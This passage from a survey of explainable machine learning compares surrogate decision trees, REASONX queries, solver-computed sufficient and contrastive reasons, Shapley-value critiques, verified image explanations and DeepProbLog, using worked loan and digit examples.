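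Calculations from Craven and Shavlik's results on new examples support the same conclusion. A stretch of DNA either is or isn't a promoter, so when the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. They disagree on 14.3% of examples, and the network is 3 percentage points more accurate, so the network alone is right on about 8.7% of examples and the tree alone on about 5.7%. Since the network was wrong on 9.4% of examples in total, the tree repeated only about 40% of its errors but matched about 90% of its correct answers. The gap is smaller for the voting data, where the same calculation shows that the tree repeated 83% of the network's errors and matched 97% of its correct answers.

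An applicant whom the network wrongly refuses has the strongest grounds for complaint. With a surrogate like the promoter tree, the published rules would more often than not grant her the loan. That is useful evidence that something went wrong, but it does not explain why the network refused her.

Even perfect agreement on real applicants would not establish that a surrogate is faithful to the network. Suppose the network relies on postcode, and applicants from certain postcodes also tend to have low incomes and defaults. A surrogate fitted only to real applicants could use income and defaults, match nearly every answer, and hide the role of postcode. TREPAN's made-up cases reduce this risk somewhat. Because the program draws each feature separately, it creates low-income applicants from every postcode, and the network's answers for them show which feature matters. However, it also creates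 applicants who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job, and may use part of a small tree to describe how the network treats them.

### Reasons taken from background knowledge

Rules drawn from a network's inputs are of little use if those inputs mean nothing to the reader. In *Logical Explanations for Deep Relational Machines Using Relevance Information*, Srinivasan, Vig and Bain (2018) therefore built networks whose inputs came from existing knowledge of the subject. Each input to these networks, called deep relational machines, is a true-or-false statement defined in logic, such as that a molecule contains a seven-membered ring connected to a lactone ring. The background knowledge defines both kinds of ring.

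The number of possible statements is enormous, so a program samples them. It picks a training example at random, works out what the background knowledge implies about it up to a set depth, and uses a random part of that description as a new input. It discards any statement that repeats an earlier one. Starting from real examples rules out impossible statements, such as one describing a railway car as both open and closed.

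Srinivasan and colleagues use a textbook problem, telling eastbound trains from westbound ones, to show how statements are built. The rule is that a train is eastbound if it has a car that is both short and closed. They split this into two inputs, "has a short car" and "has a closed car", and rewrite the rule to require both. The new rule is weaker, because a train with one short open car and one long closed car satisfies it without having a car that is both short and closed. Both inputs are clearly defined and true of that train, but the original conclusion doesn't follow from them.

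Even with meaningful inputs, the network is hard to understand because its hidden layers combine those inputs arithmetically. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that rules describing a whole network exactly may be as hard to understand as the network itself, while simpler rules may fail on many cases. They therefore explain one prediction at a time, following LIME, a method that fits a simple model to a black box's behaviour near a single case. Their program looks for a logical rule that matches the network's answers on that case and others like it.

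They report that the networks predicted as well as the best existing methods, and that the logical rules closely matched the networks' predictions within a small region. Often several rules matched equally well, so the program favoured those using terms that experts had judged relevant to the subject.

Having experts choose between rules makes the explanation more useful to a chemist, but no more faithful to the network. If two rules match the network on all the same cases, those cases cannot show which rule is closer to its computation. The experts choose by what ought to matter in chemistry, and the network may rely on something else.

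An ontology can supply the background knowledge in a more organized form. It is a machine-readable vocabulary for a subject, with axioms that state how the terms relate, for instance that every nitro group contains nitrogen. *Combining Sub-Symbolic and Symbolic Methods for Explainability* (Anna Himmelhuber and colleagues, 2021) combines an ontology with a graph neural network, which here takes in atoms and the bonds between them. Its example is Mutag, a collection of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria. One method finds the part of the molecule that most influenced the prediction, and a symbolic program then matches that part to terms and axioms in the ontology. The chemist gets a statement about a known chemical structure instead of highlighted atoms.

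### Rational reconstruction

Frank van Harmelen and Annette ten Teije included this kind of arrangement in their 2019 catalogue of hybrid systems, *A Boxology of Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems*. They use "design pattern" to mean a reusable plan for connecting learning and reasoning components. In one pattern, the learning component produces an answer, and a reasoning component uses the input, the answer and some background knowledge to infer why that answer would be right. This is a rational reconstruction, and Wick's REX had done much the same for expert systems.

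A reconstruction can be valid and well grounded but still unfaithful. For example, a network might label a molecule as mutagenic. The ontology contains an axiom that molecules with a nitro group attached to an aromatic ring are likely to be mutagenic, and this molecule has such a group. The conclusion follows from the axiom, the axiom is good chemistry, and a chemist can confirm the structure. But the network may have responded only to the molecule's size, because large molecules in its training data were more often mutagenic. The reasoning component would produce the same argument for any network that gave this answer, so the argument is not evidence of how this network works.

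Himmelhuber and colleagues match the ontology to the most influential atoms, which makes the program less likely to cite a nitro group that had no influence on the prediction. But influential atoms may affect the network's prediction for a reason other than the one in the axiom. A more direct test is to replace the nitro group with a harmless group of similar size and see whether the prediction changes.

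Whether an explanation's unfaithfulness matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A chemist deciding whether to synthesize this molecule needs a good reason to think it dangerous, and the axiom provides one. Someone deciding whether to trust the network on the next thousand molecules needs to know which features the network responds to. The argument, though sound, could badly mislead that person, because a network that detects size will miss small mutagens.

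### Rudin's objection

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, a 2019 paper by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, argues against explaining models after they are trained and calls for models that people can read from the start. Rudin argues that an explanation that completely matched what the model computes would be equivalent to the model and make the original unnecessary, while any other explanation is wrong in some cases. If an explanation is right nine times out of ten, people can't fully trust either the explanation or the model it explains.

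Rudin also denies that people have to give up accuracy to get a model they can read. She argues that simple models often do as well as complex ones when the data has meaningful columns, such as income or number of arrests, and the analyst has prepared it carefully. In one of her examples, a few rules about age and criminal history predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system used in American courts.

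The first argument is strong against surrogates presented as the reasons for a decision, and the promoter figures above show the problem in practice. It is weaker against a rational reconstruction that is not meant to describe the model, since the reconstruction only has to be correct about the subject matter. It also does not apply to methods that prove something about the model itself, such as the guaranteed reasons that solvers compute, because a proof that certain features fix the output can be exact without copying the whole model.

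Whether the claim about accuracy holds depends on the problem. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, networks beat C4.5 by 3 to 13.5 percentage points, on data with meaningful columns as well as on DNA. This is evidence against only one tree-learning program from the early 1990s, and later methods for building readable models may do better. The results also suggest that an engineer can accept most of Rudin's argument and still use a network, by training it, extracting a tree from it, and letting the tree make the decisions. TREPAN's trees were 1.4 to 3 percentage points less accurate than the networks, but a tree that makes the decision also shows exactly how it was made, so its fidelity to the discarded network no longer matters to the applicant.

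### Asking questions of a tree

Even a small decision tree can be hard to query. A loan applicant may want to know what would have led to approval, given that she cannot change her age, or whether last year's advice still holds after the bank has retrained its model. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents a tool that answers such questions. The tool works on a decision tree, which can be the deciding model itself or a surrogate for a black box, either as a whole or around one case.

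REASONX uses constraint logic programming. Like an ordinary logic program, a constraint logic program derives answers from facts and rules, but it also collects arithmetic conditions as it goes and abandons a line of derivation as soon as those conditions cannot all hold. Each path through a decision tree is already a list of such conditions, as are the facts about an applicant and any background knowledge the user adds, for example that age can only increase.

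The paper's running example has a tree with a single test, which carries over easily to the loan. Suppose the bank gives points for income and for job stability, and refuses anyone whose total is below 5. An applicant has 2 points for each. The user can then put a series of questions:

- Why was she refused? REASONX finds the path that fits her values and returns its rule: if income points plus job points are below 5, refuse.
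- What would change the result if her income stays the same? The program adds an imaginary second applicant who has the same income points and must end at "grant". Combining the conditions leaves one answer, at least 3 job points.
- What is the smallest such change? It minimizes the distance between the two applicants and returns exactly 3 job points, an increase of 1.
- What if only her income points are known? It returns both possibilities, refusal below 3 job points and approval from 3 upwards.
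- What if the bank retrains the model and the threshold rises to 6? To satisfy both trees she needs 4 job points, so advice to reach 3 would have expired.

Each answer is a set of conditions, so the user can build the next question on it or withdraw an earlier assumption. In the *REASONX* table of related methods, no other tool combines all of these features.

A demonstration on census data shows how faithful answers can expose a poor model. A decision tree predicted whether people earn more than 50,000 dollars a year and placed a 61-year-old man in the lower group. REASONX found that the prediction would change if his capital gain were between 5,095.5 and 5,316.5, or above 7,055.5, but listed no such change for gains in between. This rule describes the tree correctly, but it is hard to defend as a reason for judging someone's income. A second tree, trained on the other half of the data,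 moved the lower limit to 5,119, so a gain of 5,100 would meet the first tree's condition but not the second's.

If the tree is a surrogate, REASONX can check its advice against the black box. When an answer is a single point, REASONX runs the black box on that point. When an answer describes a region, it draws 10,000 random points from the region and reports the share on which the black box gives the same result as the tree. This share is more useful than the fidelity of the whole tree because it applies to the advice that one person receives. However, random points ignore the connections between features, so many of them may describe unlikely people, and the method works only if the answer fixes all categories and bounds all quantities.

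### What the tests of REASONX found

State and colleagues tested the tool on five datasets, mostly about credit, using 100 cases from each. The black box was XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and the surrogates were trees at most three tests deep. Surrogates for the whole model matched its predictions in 76.7% to 98.3% of cases, with the lowest figure on a set of German credit records.

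Surrogates fitted around a single case did better on four of the five datasets, and on the German records agreement rose to 95.2%. But for 35% of those applicants, the tool found no change that would reverse the decision. State and colleagues suggest that the made-up neighbours were so similar to the applicant that the black box gave them all the same decision. Their procedure varied only continuous features and held categorical ones fixed. A local surrogate can therefore score well on fidelity because the black box's decision hardly varies among the neighbours used to fit it.

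They also compared REASONX with two established tools on the census data. One of them, DiCE, searches for altered cases that would receive a different prediction. The closest alternatives from REASONX were an average distance of 0.065 from the original cases, against 0.82 or more for DiCE, on a scale where a feature's full range counts as 1. This way of comparing them favours REASONX because it measures the distance to the surrogate's boundary. A point just over that boundary may still be on the wrong side of XGBoost's, since two similar models are most likely to differ near the boundary. DiCE also found an alternative in every case, while REASONX failed in 4%.

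The other tool, Anchors, finds a short rule for which the model almost always gives matching cases the same prediction as the case in question. Rules from REASONX were more precise (96% to 99%, against 89% to 93%) and covered two to four times as many cases, but they were longer. REASONX also returned no rule for 8% to 30% of cases, depending on the settings, because it gives none when the surrogate disagrees with the model or is not confident enough. Its averages therefore leave out many of the difficult cases that are included in the averages for Anchors.

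The census experiments also bear on Rudin's claim about accuracy. XGBoost was right on 85.1% of cases, a small neural network on 81.4%, and a readable tree of depth three on 80.2%. The network therefore beat the tree by 1.2 percentage points, and XGBoost beat it by 4.9. A tree that shallow is a weak example of a readable model, so a better one may narrow the gap.

In another demonstration, State and colleagues looked for decisions that would change with a person's age, race or sex. A tree trained on the data depended on these attributes more than the surrogate for XGBoost did. A regulator could not clear XGBoost on this evidence, because a small surrogate can use only a few features and may leave out a dependence on race that affects relatively few people.

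State and colleagues have not yet tested the tool with users. It requires some Python programming, so for now a developer, not the applicant, would ask the questions. They also warn against treating its answers as guarantees. The smallest numerical change may not be the easiest for an applicant to make, and the bank may replace the model before the applicant has made it.

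## Reasons computed from the model by a solver, from 2018

A decision tree that imitates a black-box model may disagree with it about the person who wants reasons, and comparing the two on random inputs only estimates how often this happens. From 2018, several research groups instead translated the trained model itself into logic or arithmetic and used a solver to prove which facts about a case were enough to produce the model's output. Such a proof covers every input the constraints allow.

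### Facts that settle a case and facts that could overturn it

Suppose a bank gives 3 points for an income above 1,000 euros (a), 2 for a stable job (b), 2 for a record without recent defaults (c) and 1 for a savings account (d). Each feature is 1 if the applicant has it and 0 if not, and the bank approves the loan when

3a + 2b + 2c + d ≥ 5

One applicant has the income, the job and the clean record but no savings account, so a = b = c = 1 and d = 0. She scores 7 and gets the loan.

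Her income and job would have been enough by themselves, because together they are worth 5 points whatever the rest of the form contains. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, gave this idea an exact definition, and Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, named it a sufficient reason. If f is the model and v is the case, a set of features S is a sufficient reason when

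- f(x) = f(v) for every input x that has the same values as v on all the features in S, and
- removing any feature from S breaks this guarantee.

The applicant has exactly two sufficient reasons, {a, b} and {a, c}. The job and the clean record do not form a third, since they are worth only 4 points without the income. A sufficient reason contains no unnecessary features, but another reason for the same case may be shorter.

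A contrastive explanation instead identifies what could have changed the outcome. It is a set T of features such that changing only those features can alter the output, and no smaller part of T is enough. The applicant also has two of these. One is {a}, because without her income she would score 4. The other is {b, c}, because without both the job and the clean record she would score 3, while losing only one of them would leave her with 5 points and the loan.

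Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that each of these families determines the other. Their theorem uses minimal hitting sets. A hitting set for a family of sets contains at least one member of each, and it is minimal if it has no member to spare. In the example:

- To hit both {a, b} and {a, c}, either take a, or leave a out and take both b and c. The minimal hitting sets are {a} and {b, c}, the contrastive explanations.
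- To hit both {a} and {b, c}, take a and add either b or c. The minimal hitting sets are {a, b} and {a, c}, the sufficient reasons.

This holds for any model. If a sufficient reason shared no feature with some contrastive explanation, changing only the features in the contrastive explanation would alter the output while leaving every feature in the sufficient reason unchanged. But those unchanged values guarantee the same output, so the two sets must overlap. Conversely, any set that overlaps with every contrastive explanation is sufficient, because fixing its features blocks every way of changing the output.

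A feature therefore belongs to some sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some contrastive explanation. The savings account appears in no explanation of either kind, so researchers call it irrelevant to this case, although it can matter for other applicants.

### Freeing one feature at a time

The points rule is already a constraint that a solver can read. A neural network needs translating first. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, worked with networks whose units output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For each unit they introduced two numbers, y and s, neither of which may be negative, and a switch z that is 0 or 1:

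weighted sum = y − s

if z = 1, then y = 0; if z = 0, then s = 0

Here y is the unit's output. In one of their examples, the weighted sum is 2x₁ − x₂ − 1. With inputs of 1 and 3, the sum is −2, and the constraints allow only y = 0 and s = 2. With inputs of 3 and 1, the sum is 4, so y = 4 and s = 0. Writing these constraints for every unit turns the network into linear equations with some on-off variables, which mixed-integer linear programming solvers accept.

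The engineer then fixes some features and has the solver search for a different output. Any solution it finds is a counterexample, an imaginary applicant who shares those features but gets the other decision.

The deletion algorithm uses this test to shrink the full list of features. It frees one feature, asks the solver whether the output can now change, and restores the feature if so. For the applicant, taking the features in alphabetical order:

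| Feature tested | Features held fixed | Lowest possible score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, c, d | 4 | The decision can change, so restore a |
| b | a, c, d | 5 | Leave b free |
| c | a, d | 3 | The decision can change, so restore c |
| d | a, c | 5 | Leave d free |

The algorithm returns {a, c}. If it had tested c before b, it would have returned {a, b}. One pass is enough. Freeing more features only gives the solver more ways to change the output, so a feature that was necessary earlier stays necessary.

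Finding the shortest reason takes more work. Ignatiev and colleagues used hitting sets for this too. Their program picks the smallest set of features that includes at least one feature changed in each counterexample found so far, and the solver tests it. If the test fails, the program records which features were changed in the new counterexample and picks another set. The first set to pass is a shortest reason, but in the worst case the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of features.

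They tried both methods on 12 datasets with 9 to 32 features, using networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. The deletion algorithm took less than a second per case on average. Its reasons contained 60.5% of the features, averaged over the datasets. On a set of Australian credit records, the reasons ranged from 1 feature to all 14. An applicant given all 14 features as the reason learns only that the decision depended on her whole application. Looking for the shortest reasons helped little. The program could not finish within half an hour on three datasets, and on the other nine the shortest reasons still averaged 52.6% of the features.

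These reasons would expose the misleading letter in which a bank cites income and defaults while its network relies on postcode. With income and defaults fixed and postcode free, the solver would find a postcode that lowers the score below the threshold, so the cited facts would fail the test. Passing the test is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a sufficient reason describes only which outputs go with which inputs. Two networks that always agree have the same sufficient reasons even if they compute their answers differently.

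### Which models are easy to explain

The points rule doesn't need a solver. The applicant has 2 points more than she needs. Losing the income would lower her score by 3 points, and losing the job or the clean record would lower it by 2 each. Freeing the savings account would lose no points because she doesn't have one. The bank can free any group of features that would lose her at most 2 points in total, which means d together with either b or c. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020) proves that finding one sufficient reason for any additive model of this kind takes only polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows as a fixed power of the model's size and does not multiply with each added feature. Further reasons can follow at similarly short intervals.

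*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) cites a similar result for models written out as truth tables, which list the output for every possible input. The result has limited use because the tables grow so quickly. Four yes-or-no features need 16 rows, and 30 need more than a billion.

Decision trees fall in between. According to *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022), a simple algorithm quickly finds a reason with no unnecessary features, but finding a shortest reason is hard. Contrastive explanations are easier to find, and *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows how to list all of them for a case in polynomial time. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, found the same asymmetry for a broader class of models. So if the bank uses a tree, it can more easily give a refused applicant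 every minimal set of changes that could reverse the decision than a shortest reason for it.

State and colleagues describe sufficient reasons as generally intractable, which is too pessimistic for an ordinary decision tree if any reason without unnecessary features is acceptable. Their better objection is that the definition requires a value for every feature, so the deletion algorithm cannot handle applicants whose feature values are only partly known, whereas REASONX can.

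Computing even one reason for a neural network's prediction can take a long time. The deletion algorithm makes one solver call per feature, and for networks of the kind described above, each call solves an NP-complete problem. Every known method for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case, though many practical cases are much easier.

Shih and colleagues did the hard computation in advance by compiling a probabilistic classifier into a decision diagram, a branching chart of yes-or-no tests whose branches can rejoin. The diagram gives the same answer as the classifier on every input. It can be exponentially large, but once it exists, answering many questions about the classifier takes little computation. Their classifier predicted a US House member's party from 16 votes. Its diagram had only 630 nodes, and computing all the sufficient reasons for a member's prediction took about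 0.02 seconds on average.

One Republican's record had 30 sufficient reasons, the shortest using 9 votes. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four neural networks on the same data and obtained reasons of 3 to 5 votes for the same man. They suggest that neural networks may generalize better, but the networks may equally have ignored most of the record. A short reason is easier to read, but it doesn't show that the few facts the model needs are good evidence of party.

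### The Shapley value of a missing savings account

Critics could use sufficient reasons as an exact standard for judging SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features. The savings account is irrelevant to the applicant's approval, so one might expect its share of the prediction to be zero.

Assume that all 16 combinations of the four features are equally likely. The model approves 7 of them, so the base value is 7/16. The Shapley value of d is the average change in the approval rate when d = 0 becomes known, over all 24 orders in which the four values could come in. If a is already known, learning d never changes the rate. In the remaining orders:

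| Known before d | Approval rate before | Approval rate after | Change | Share of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7/16 | 3/8 | −1/16 | 1/4 |
| b | 5/8 | 1/2 | −1/8 | 1/12 |
| c | 5/8 | 1/2 | −1/8 | 1/12 |
| b and c | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/12 |

Multiplying each change by its share of orders and adding the products gives −11/192, or about −0.06. The same calculation gives 77/192 for the income and 21/192 each for the job and the clean record. These four results and the base value add up to 1, the model's output for an approval.

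Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva regard results like this as a refutation of Shapley values as explanations. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that even exact Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one, and can be non-zero for an irrelevant feature or zero for a relevant one. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) presents a decision tree in which the feature with the largest absolute Shapley value is irrelevant. The sign can also mislead. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) points out that an irrelevant feature is never necessary for keeping or changing a prediction, yet an applicant who saw −0.06 might think that her missing savings account had counted against her and that opening one would make approval safer.

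An invented model with two features shows how bad the mismatch can get. It predicts how many payments a borrower will miss. It predicts 1 for anyone with a guarantor. For people without one, it predicts 0 if they own their home and 4 if they don't. For a homeowner with a guarantor, the guarantor alone fixes the prediction at 1, so home ownership is irrelevant. If all four combinations are equally likely, the average prediction is 1.5. Learning about the guarantor first lowers the average from 1.5 to 1, while learning about the guarantor after the home raises it from 0.5 to 1. These changes cancel out, so the guarantor gets a Shapley value of 0 and the home gets −0.5.

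*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports the main reply, which is that the two methods measure different things, and that Shapley values may be a sound measure of importance rather than relevance. The bank example partly supports this. If the applicant's income fell below 1,000 euros, she would have 4 points, and a savings account would decide the outcome. The Shapley value averages over such situations, while a sufficient reason leaves them out. The calculation doesn't violate its own axioms either, because they guarantee a value of zero only to a feature that never affects the model's average output, whichever other features are known.

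Huang and Marques-Silva answer that a measure of importance cannot be sound if it gives zero to a feature that is crucial to the prediction. They also quote earlier advocates of Shapley values, who promised that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" would get a contribution of 0. The dispute is largely about what "the prediction" means. The promise holds if it means the model's behaviour over all applicants, but not if it means the output for this applicant, so a bank should not present the numbers as its reasons for one decision.

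The proofs show that such models exist, but not how often the problem arises in practice. In experiments from 2020, Ignatiev and colleagues found a strong correlation between contrastive explanations and the output of SHAP, so the two often pick out similar features. *The Explanation Game* (2025), however, reports experiments that it presents as conclusive evidence of flaws in both the SHAP tool and the theory.

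The critics have since moved towards repairing Shapley values. *The Explanation Game* advises against the existing versions where rigour matters most, but proposes a new definition meant to avoid the known failures. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) lists alternatives from other groups, including power indices, which measure how much influence each member of a voting body has. One standard index gives a set of features the value 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 if it doesn't, then averages each feature's contribution over all orders, as before. For the loan applicant, this gives 2/3 to the income, 1/6 each to the job and the clean record, and 0 to the savings account. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, still object that the non-symbolic methods in common use lack rigour and can mislead people who use them to make decisions.

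### From loan forms to images

Images have far more features than loan forms. Ignatiev and colleagues' 2018 experiments included scanned handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, with 784 pixels per image. Their networks had 15 or 20 hidden units and distinguished only two digits, such as 1 and 3. Even so, one reason took 53 seconds to compute on average and contained 64% of the pixels. Because the program tested pixels from the top left to the bottom right, it tended to drop those at the top of the image and keep those at the bottom. The result was logically correct but gave no useful hint of why the image was a 3. Starting with the pixels farthest from the centre produced quite different reasons.

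*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) narrowed the guarantee by letting each unfixed pixel vary only by a set amount, such as 5% of the full brightness range, instead of over all possible values. Programs for verifying neural networks could already answer questions of this form, because engineers use them to check that slight noise cannot change a network's output. VeriX runs the deletion algorithm with such a verifier as its solver. It measures how much each pixel affects the network's confidence and tests the pixels with the least effect first.

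On MNIST digits, with changes of up to 5%, VeriX's reasons averaged 181 pixels and took 175 seconds to compute. Testing the pixels in random order gave larger reasons, averaging 294 pixels. On German traffic signs, with changes of up to 0.5%, VeriX's reasons averaged 357 pixels and took 854 seconds. VeriX also keeps the verifier's counterexample for every pixel in the reason, so a user can see what the network might have misclassified the image as.

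For a handwritten 2, VeriX kept part of the black background as well as the white strokes, because white pixels along the left or in the middle could turn the digit into a 0 or a 3. When Wu and colleagues applied the method to a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway, the reasons included the painted centreline and a stretch of bare tarmac where a line might have been.

Wu and colleagues compared VeriX with Anchors, which picks out regions of an image. When they pasted each region chosen by Anchors onto other images 1,000 times, the prediction stayed the same every time for only 37 of 100 digits and 15 of 100 traffic signs. In one case, it changed from "keep right" to "yield" with 99.92% confidence. They list VeriX as 100% robust, but its guarantee covers changes of at most 5% or 0.5%, and replacing the background with another image is a far larger change. The comparison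 shows that Anchors offers no guarantee, but it doesn't show that VeriX's reasons would pass the same test.

The size of the permitted change also affects what the reason means. For one handwritten 0, allowing changes of 1% made every pixel irrelevant, because no change that small could alter the output. The reason was then empty, although the network had presumably relied on something in the image to recognize the digit. A VeriX reason lists the pixels that must stay fixed to guarantee that small changes to the others won't alter the output. This is useful to an engineer worried about glare on a camera, but it only partly explains why the network classified the image as a 0.

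### Sizes and running times by 2026

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the number of calls to the verifier. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduced VeriX+, which tests pixels in batches and splits a batch in half when the test fails. The features in a batch must be tested together, because ignoring them all may change the prediction even if ignoring any one of them would not. For example, the bank can ignore either the applicant's job or her clean record, but not both.

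*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many pixels at once without this mistake. It computes a linear upper limit on how much each rival class's score could gain on the predicted class's. Within that limit each pixel has a worst-case contribution, as each feature did in the points rule, so the program can free pixels until their combined contributions use up the margin. It then recomputes the limits, which are tighter now that fewer pixels can still vary, and looks for more pixels to free. Because the limits overestimate how much the rivals could gain, the program may keep pixels it could have freed. The remaining set is still sufficient, and a final run of VeriX+ can remove the unnecessary pixels.

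The table shows the average number of features in a reason and the average time per image. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights across the whole image, while each unit in a fully connected network takes input from the whole previous layer.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME followed by VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 in 14 s | 224 in 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 57 s | 114 in 34 s |
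| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 in 56 s | 333 in 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 in 185 s | 322 in 138 s |

Boumazouza and colleagues describe their reasons as consistently smaller, but those for the fully connected traffic-sign network were slightly larger. The gain in speed is clearer. Without the final run, FAME took 7 seconds on the convolutional traffic-sign network and returned reasons of the same average size. The researchers also report the first reasons of this kind for a residual network, which is a deeper design, trained on small colour photographs.

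Three 2025 papers from other groups reduce the computation in different ways. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* computes reasons on a simplified version of the network and restores detail where necessary. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* needs only one solver query per explanation, so it scales better than VeriX to larger images but worse to deeper networks. It returns a region described by inequalities instead of a list of fixed values. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* reports speed-ups of up to ten times on small fully connected networks. For larger convolutional networks, it relaxes the definition to allow for pixels that a verifier cannot resolve in practice.

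All of these networks are far smaller than those in commercial image or language systems. Progress since 2018 has still been considerable, from networks with 20 hidden units that distinguished two digits to convolutional networks that classify traffic signs.

### Long reasons, rival reasons and impossible applicants

Few people could use a list of 114 pixels as a reason, and faster solvers do not make the reasons shorter. One way to shorten them is to accept a high probability instead of a guarantee. If the bank fixes only the loan applicant's income, the model approves 6 of the 8 remaining combinations, so an explanation that allows exceptions in a quarter of cases could give the income alone. However, some people with the stated reason would then get the opposite decision, and the probability depends on how common the bank assumes each combination to be.

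Probabilities can also make the deletion algorithm stop too early. It frees one feature at a time in a single pass, but a set of features can now pass the test while a larger set that includes it fails. For example, fixing the job alone gives an approval rate of 5/8, but fixing the job and the missing savings account lowers it to 1/2. If the required rate is 0.6, the first set passes and the second fails. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) extends the hitting-set relationship to probabilistic reasons, pairing them with sets of features whose change is likely enough to alter the output.

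A second difficulty is that whoever issues the explanation can choose among several sufficient reasons. Darwiche and Hirth describe a college that admits applicants who pass an entrance exam and meet at least one of four conditions: they have applied before, have a high grade average, have work experience or come from a rich town. Susan passed the exam and meets only two of the conditions, high grades and a rich town. Passing the exam is a sufficient reason to admit her when combined with either one. The college would surely prefer to give the reason that mentions her grades, and that explanation would be true.

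The reason it left out proves that the classifier discriminates. Neither the exam nor the town can be dropped from that reason, so passing the exam alone is not sufficient, and the classifier would reject some applicant who passed. If that applicant came from a rich town and nothing else changed, the classifier would admit them. Susan would have been admitted on her grades whatever her town, but the full list of her reasons shows that other applicants' outcomes do depend on town. A regulator could not get this kind of proof from a surrogate.

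Darwiche and Hirth therefore define the complete reason, which joins all the sufficient reasons with "or". For the loan applicant, the complete reason is income and either a stable job or a clean record. Income is necessary, since it appears in both sufficient reasons. A reader would have more trouble with the congressman's complete reason, which joins 30 sufficient reasons.

A related problem is that an applicant can't tell from a reason that includes an income of exactly 1,240 euros whether 1,200 would have been enough. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) lets each feature in a reason take a set of values, such as any income above 1,000 euros, and keeps the link with contrastive explanations. The general sufficient reasons in *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) similarly replace narrow conditions with weaker ones that convey more about the decision.

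Solvers also consider applicants who cannot exist. Suppose every stable job in the country pays more than 1,000 euros a month. Without this information, the solver allows for people who have a stable job and a low income, so its reason has to list both the stable job and the income. Adding the constraint "if b = 1, then a = 1" rules those people out. The stable job is then a sufficient reason by itself, because it guarantees the income and therefore 5 points. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) supplies background knowledge to the solver in this way. The knowledge has to be correct, because if a few stable jobs pay less than 1,000 euros, the solver will certify a reason that fails for the people who hold them.

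Even with these remedies, the reasons are still stated in terms of the model's inputs. This works for a loan form, whose fields already have names. For a photograph of a road, the solver can prove that certain pixels guarantee the output "stop", but it can't give a reason that mentions a pedestrian. That requires a component that turns pixels into named concepts. A solver can then compute sufficient reasons over those concepts as easily as over income and defaults. The proof takes the component's output as given, even if the component is wrong about whether there is a pedestrian in the road.

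## Neural networks that pass symbols to a logic program, from 2018

From 2018, several groups built neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. In these systems, the network supplies symbols and a logic program derives the answer from them. The statement "pedestrian present" is a better reason for stopping a car than a list of pixels, provided the system uses it to decide.

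### Adding two handwritten digits

The standard test problem is to add two digits, each given as a scanned image. An ordinary neural network can learn to do this by treating the 19 possible sums as classes, but its answer doesn't show which digits it recognized. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) instead uses a network to classify one digit at a time and a logic program to add the results with a single rule: if image A shows the digit M, image B shows the digit N, and Z = M + N, then the sum of A and B is Z.

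Their programming language, also called DeepProbLog, extends an older one, ProbLog, in which the programmer can attach a probability to a fact. In DeepProbLog, the probability can come from a neural network instead. Suppose the network gives image A a probability of 0.9 of being a 2 and 0.1 of being a 3. For image B, it gives 0.8 to 3 and 0.2 to 2. To find the probability that the sum is 5, the program takes these steps:

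1. It works backwards from the query to find every instance of the rule that could prove it, such as 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. It drops the digits above 5, which cannot contribute.
2. It runs the network on both images and attaches the resulting probabilities to the symbols.
3. It rewrites what is left as one logical formula. Without the readings that have a probability of 0, this is "A is 2 and B is 3, or A is 3 and B is 2".
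4. It compiles the formula into an arithmetic circuit, where each "and" becomes a multiplication and each "or" an addition.
5. It evaluates the circuit.

Each way of proving the answer is a derivation, and here there are two:

- 2 + 3: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
- 3 + 2: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

The sum is therefore 5 with probability 0.74. The same calculation gives 0.18 for a sum of 4 and 0.08 for 6.

Adding the derivations' probabilities works because the derivations exclude each other. In another example from the paper, two derivations can both be true at once. Mary calls if an alarm goes off and she hears it, and either a burglary or an earthquake sets it off. The probabilities are 0.1 for a burglary, 0.2 for an earthquake and 0.5 for Mary hearing the alarm. The two derivations have probabilities of 0.05 and 0.10, but their total of 0.15 counts twice the case where both events happen. ProbLog gets the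 correct figure, 0.14, by adding up the probabilities of the possible worlds in which Mary calls, where a possible world is one way of making each fact true or false. This is called weighted model counting. Step 4 puts the formula into a form that lets the program do this without listing the worlds.

### Checking and correcting a symbol

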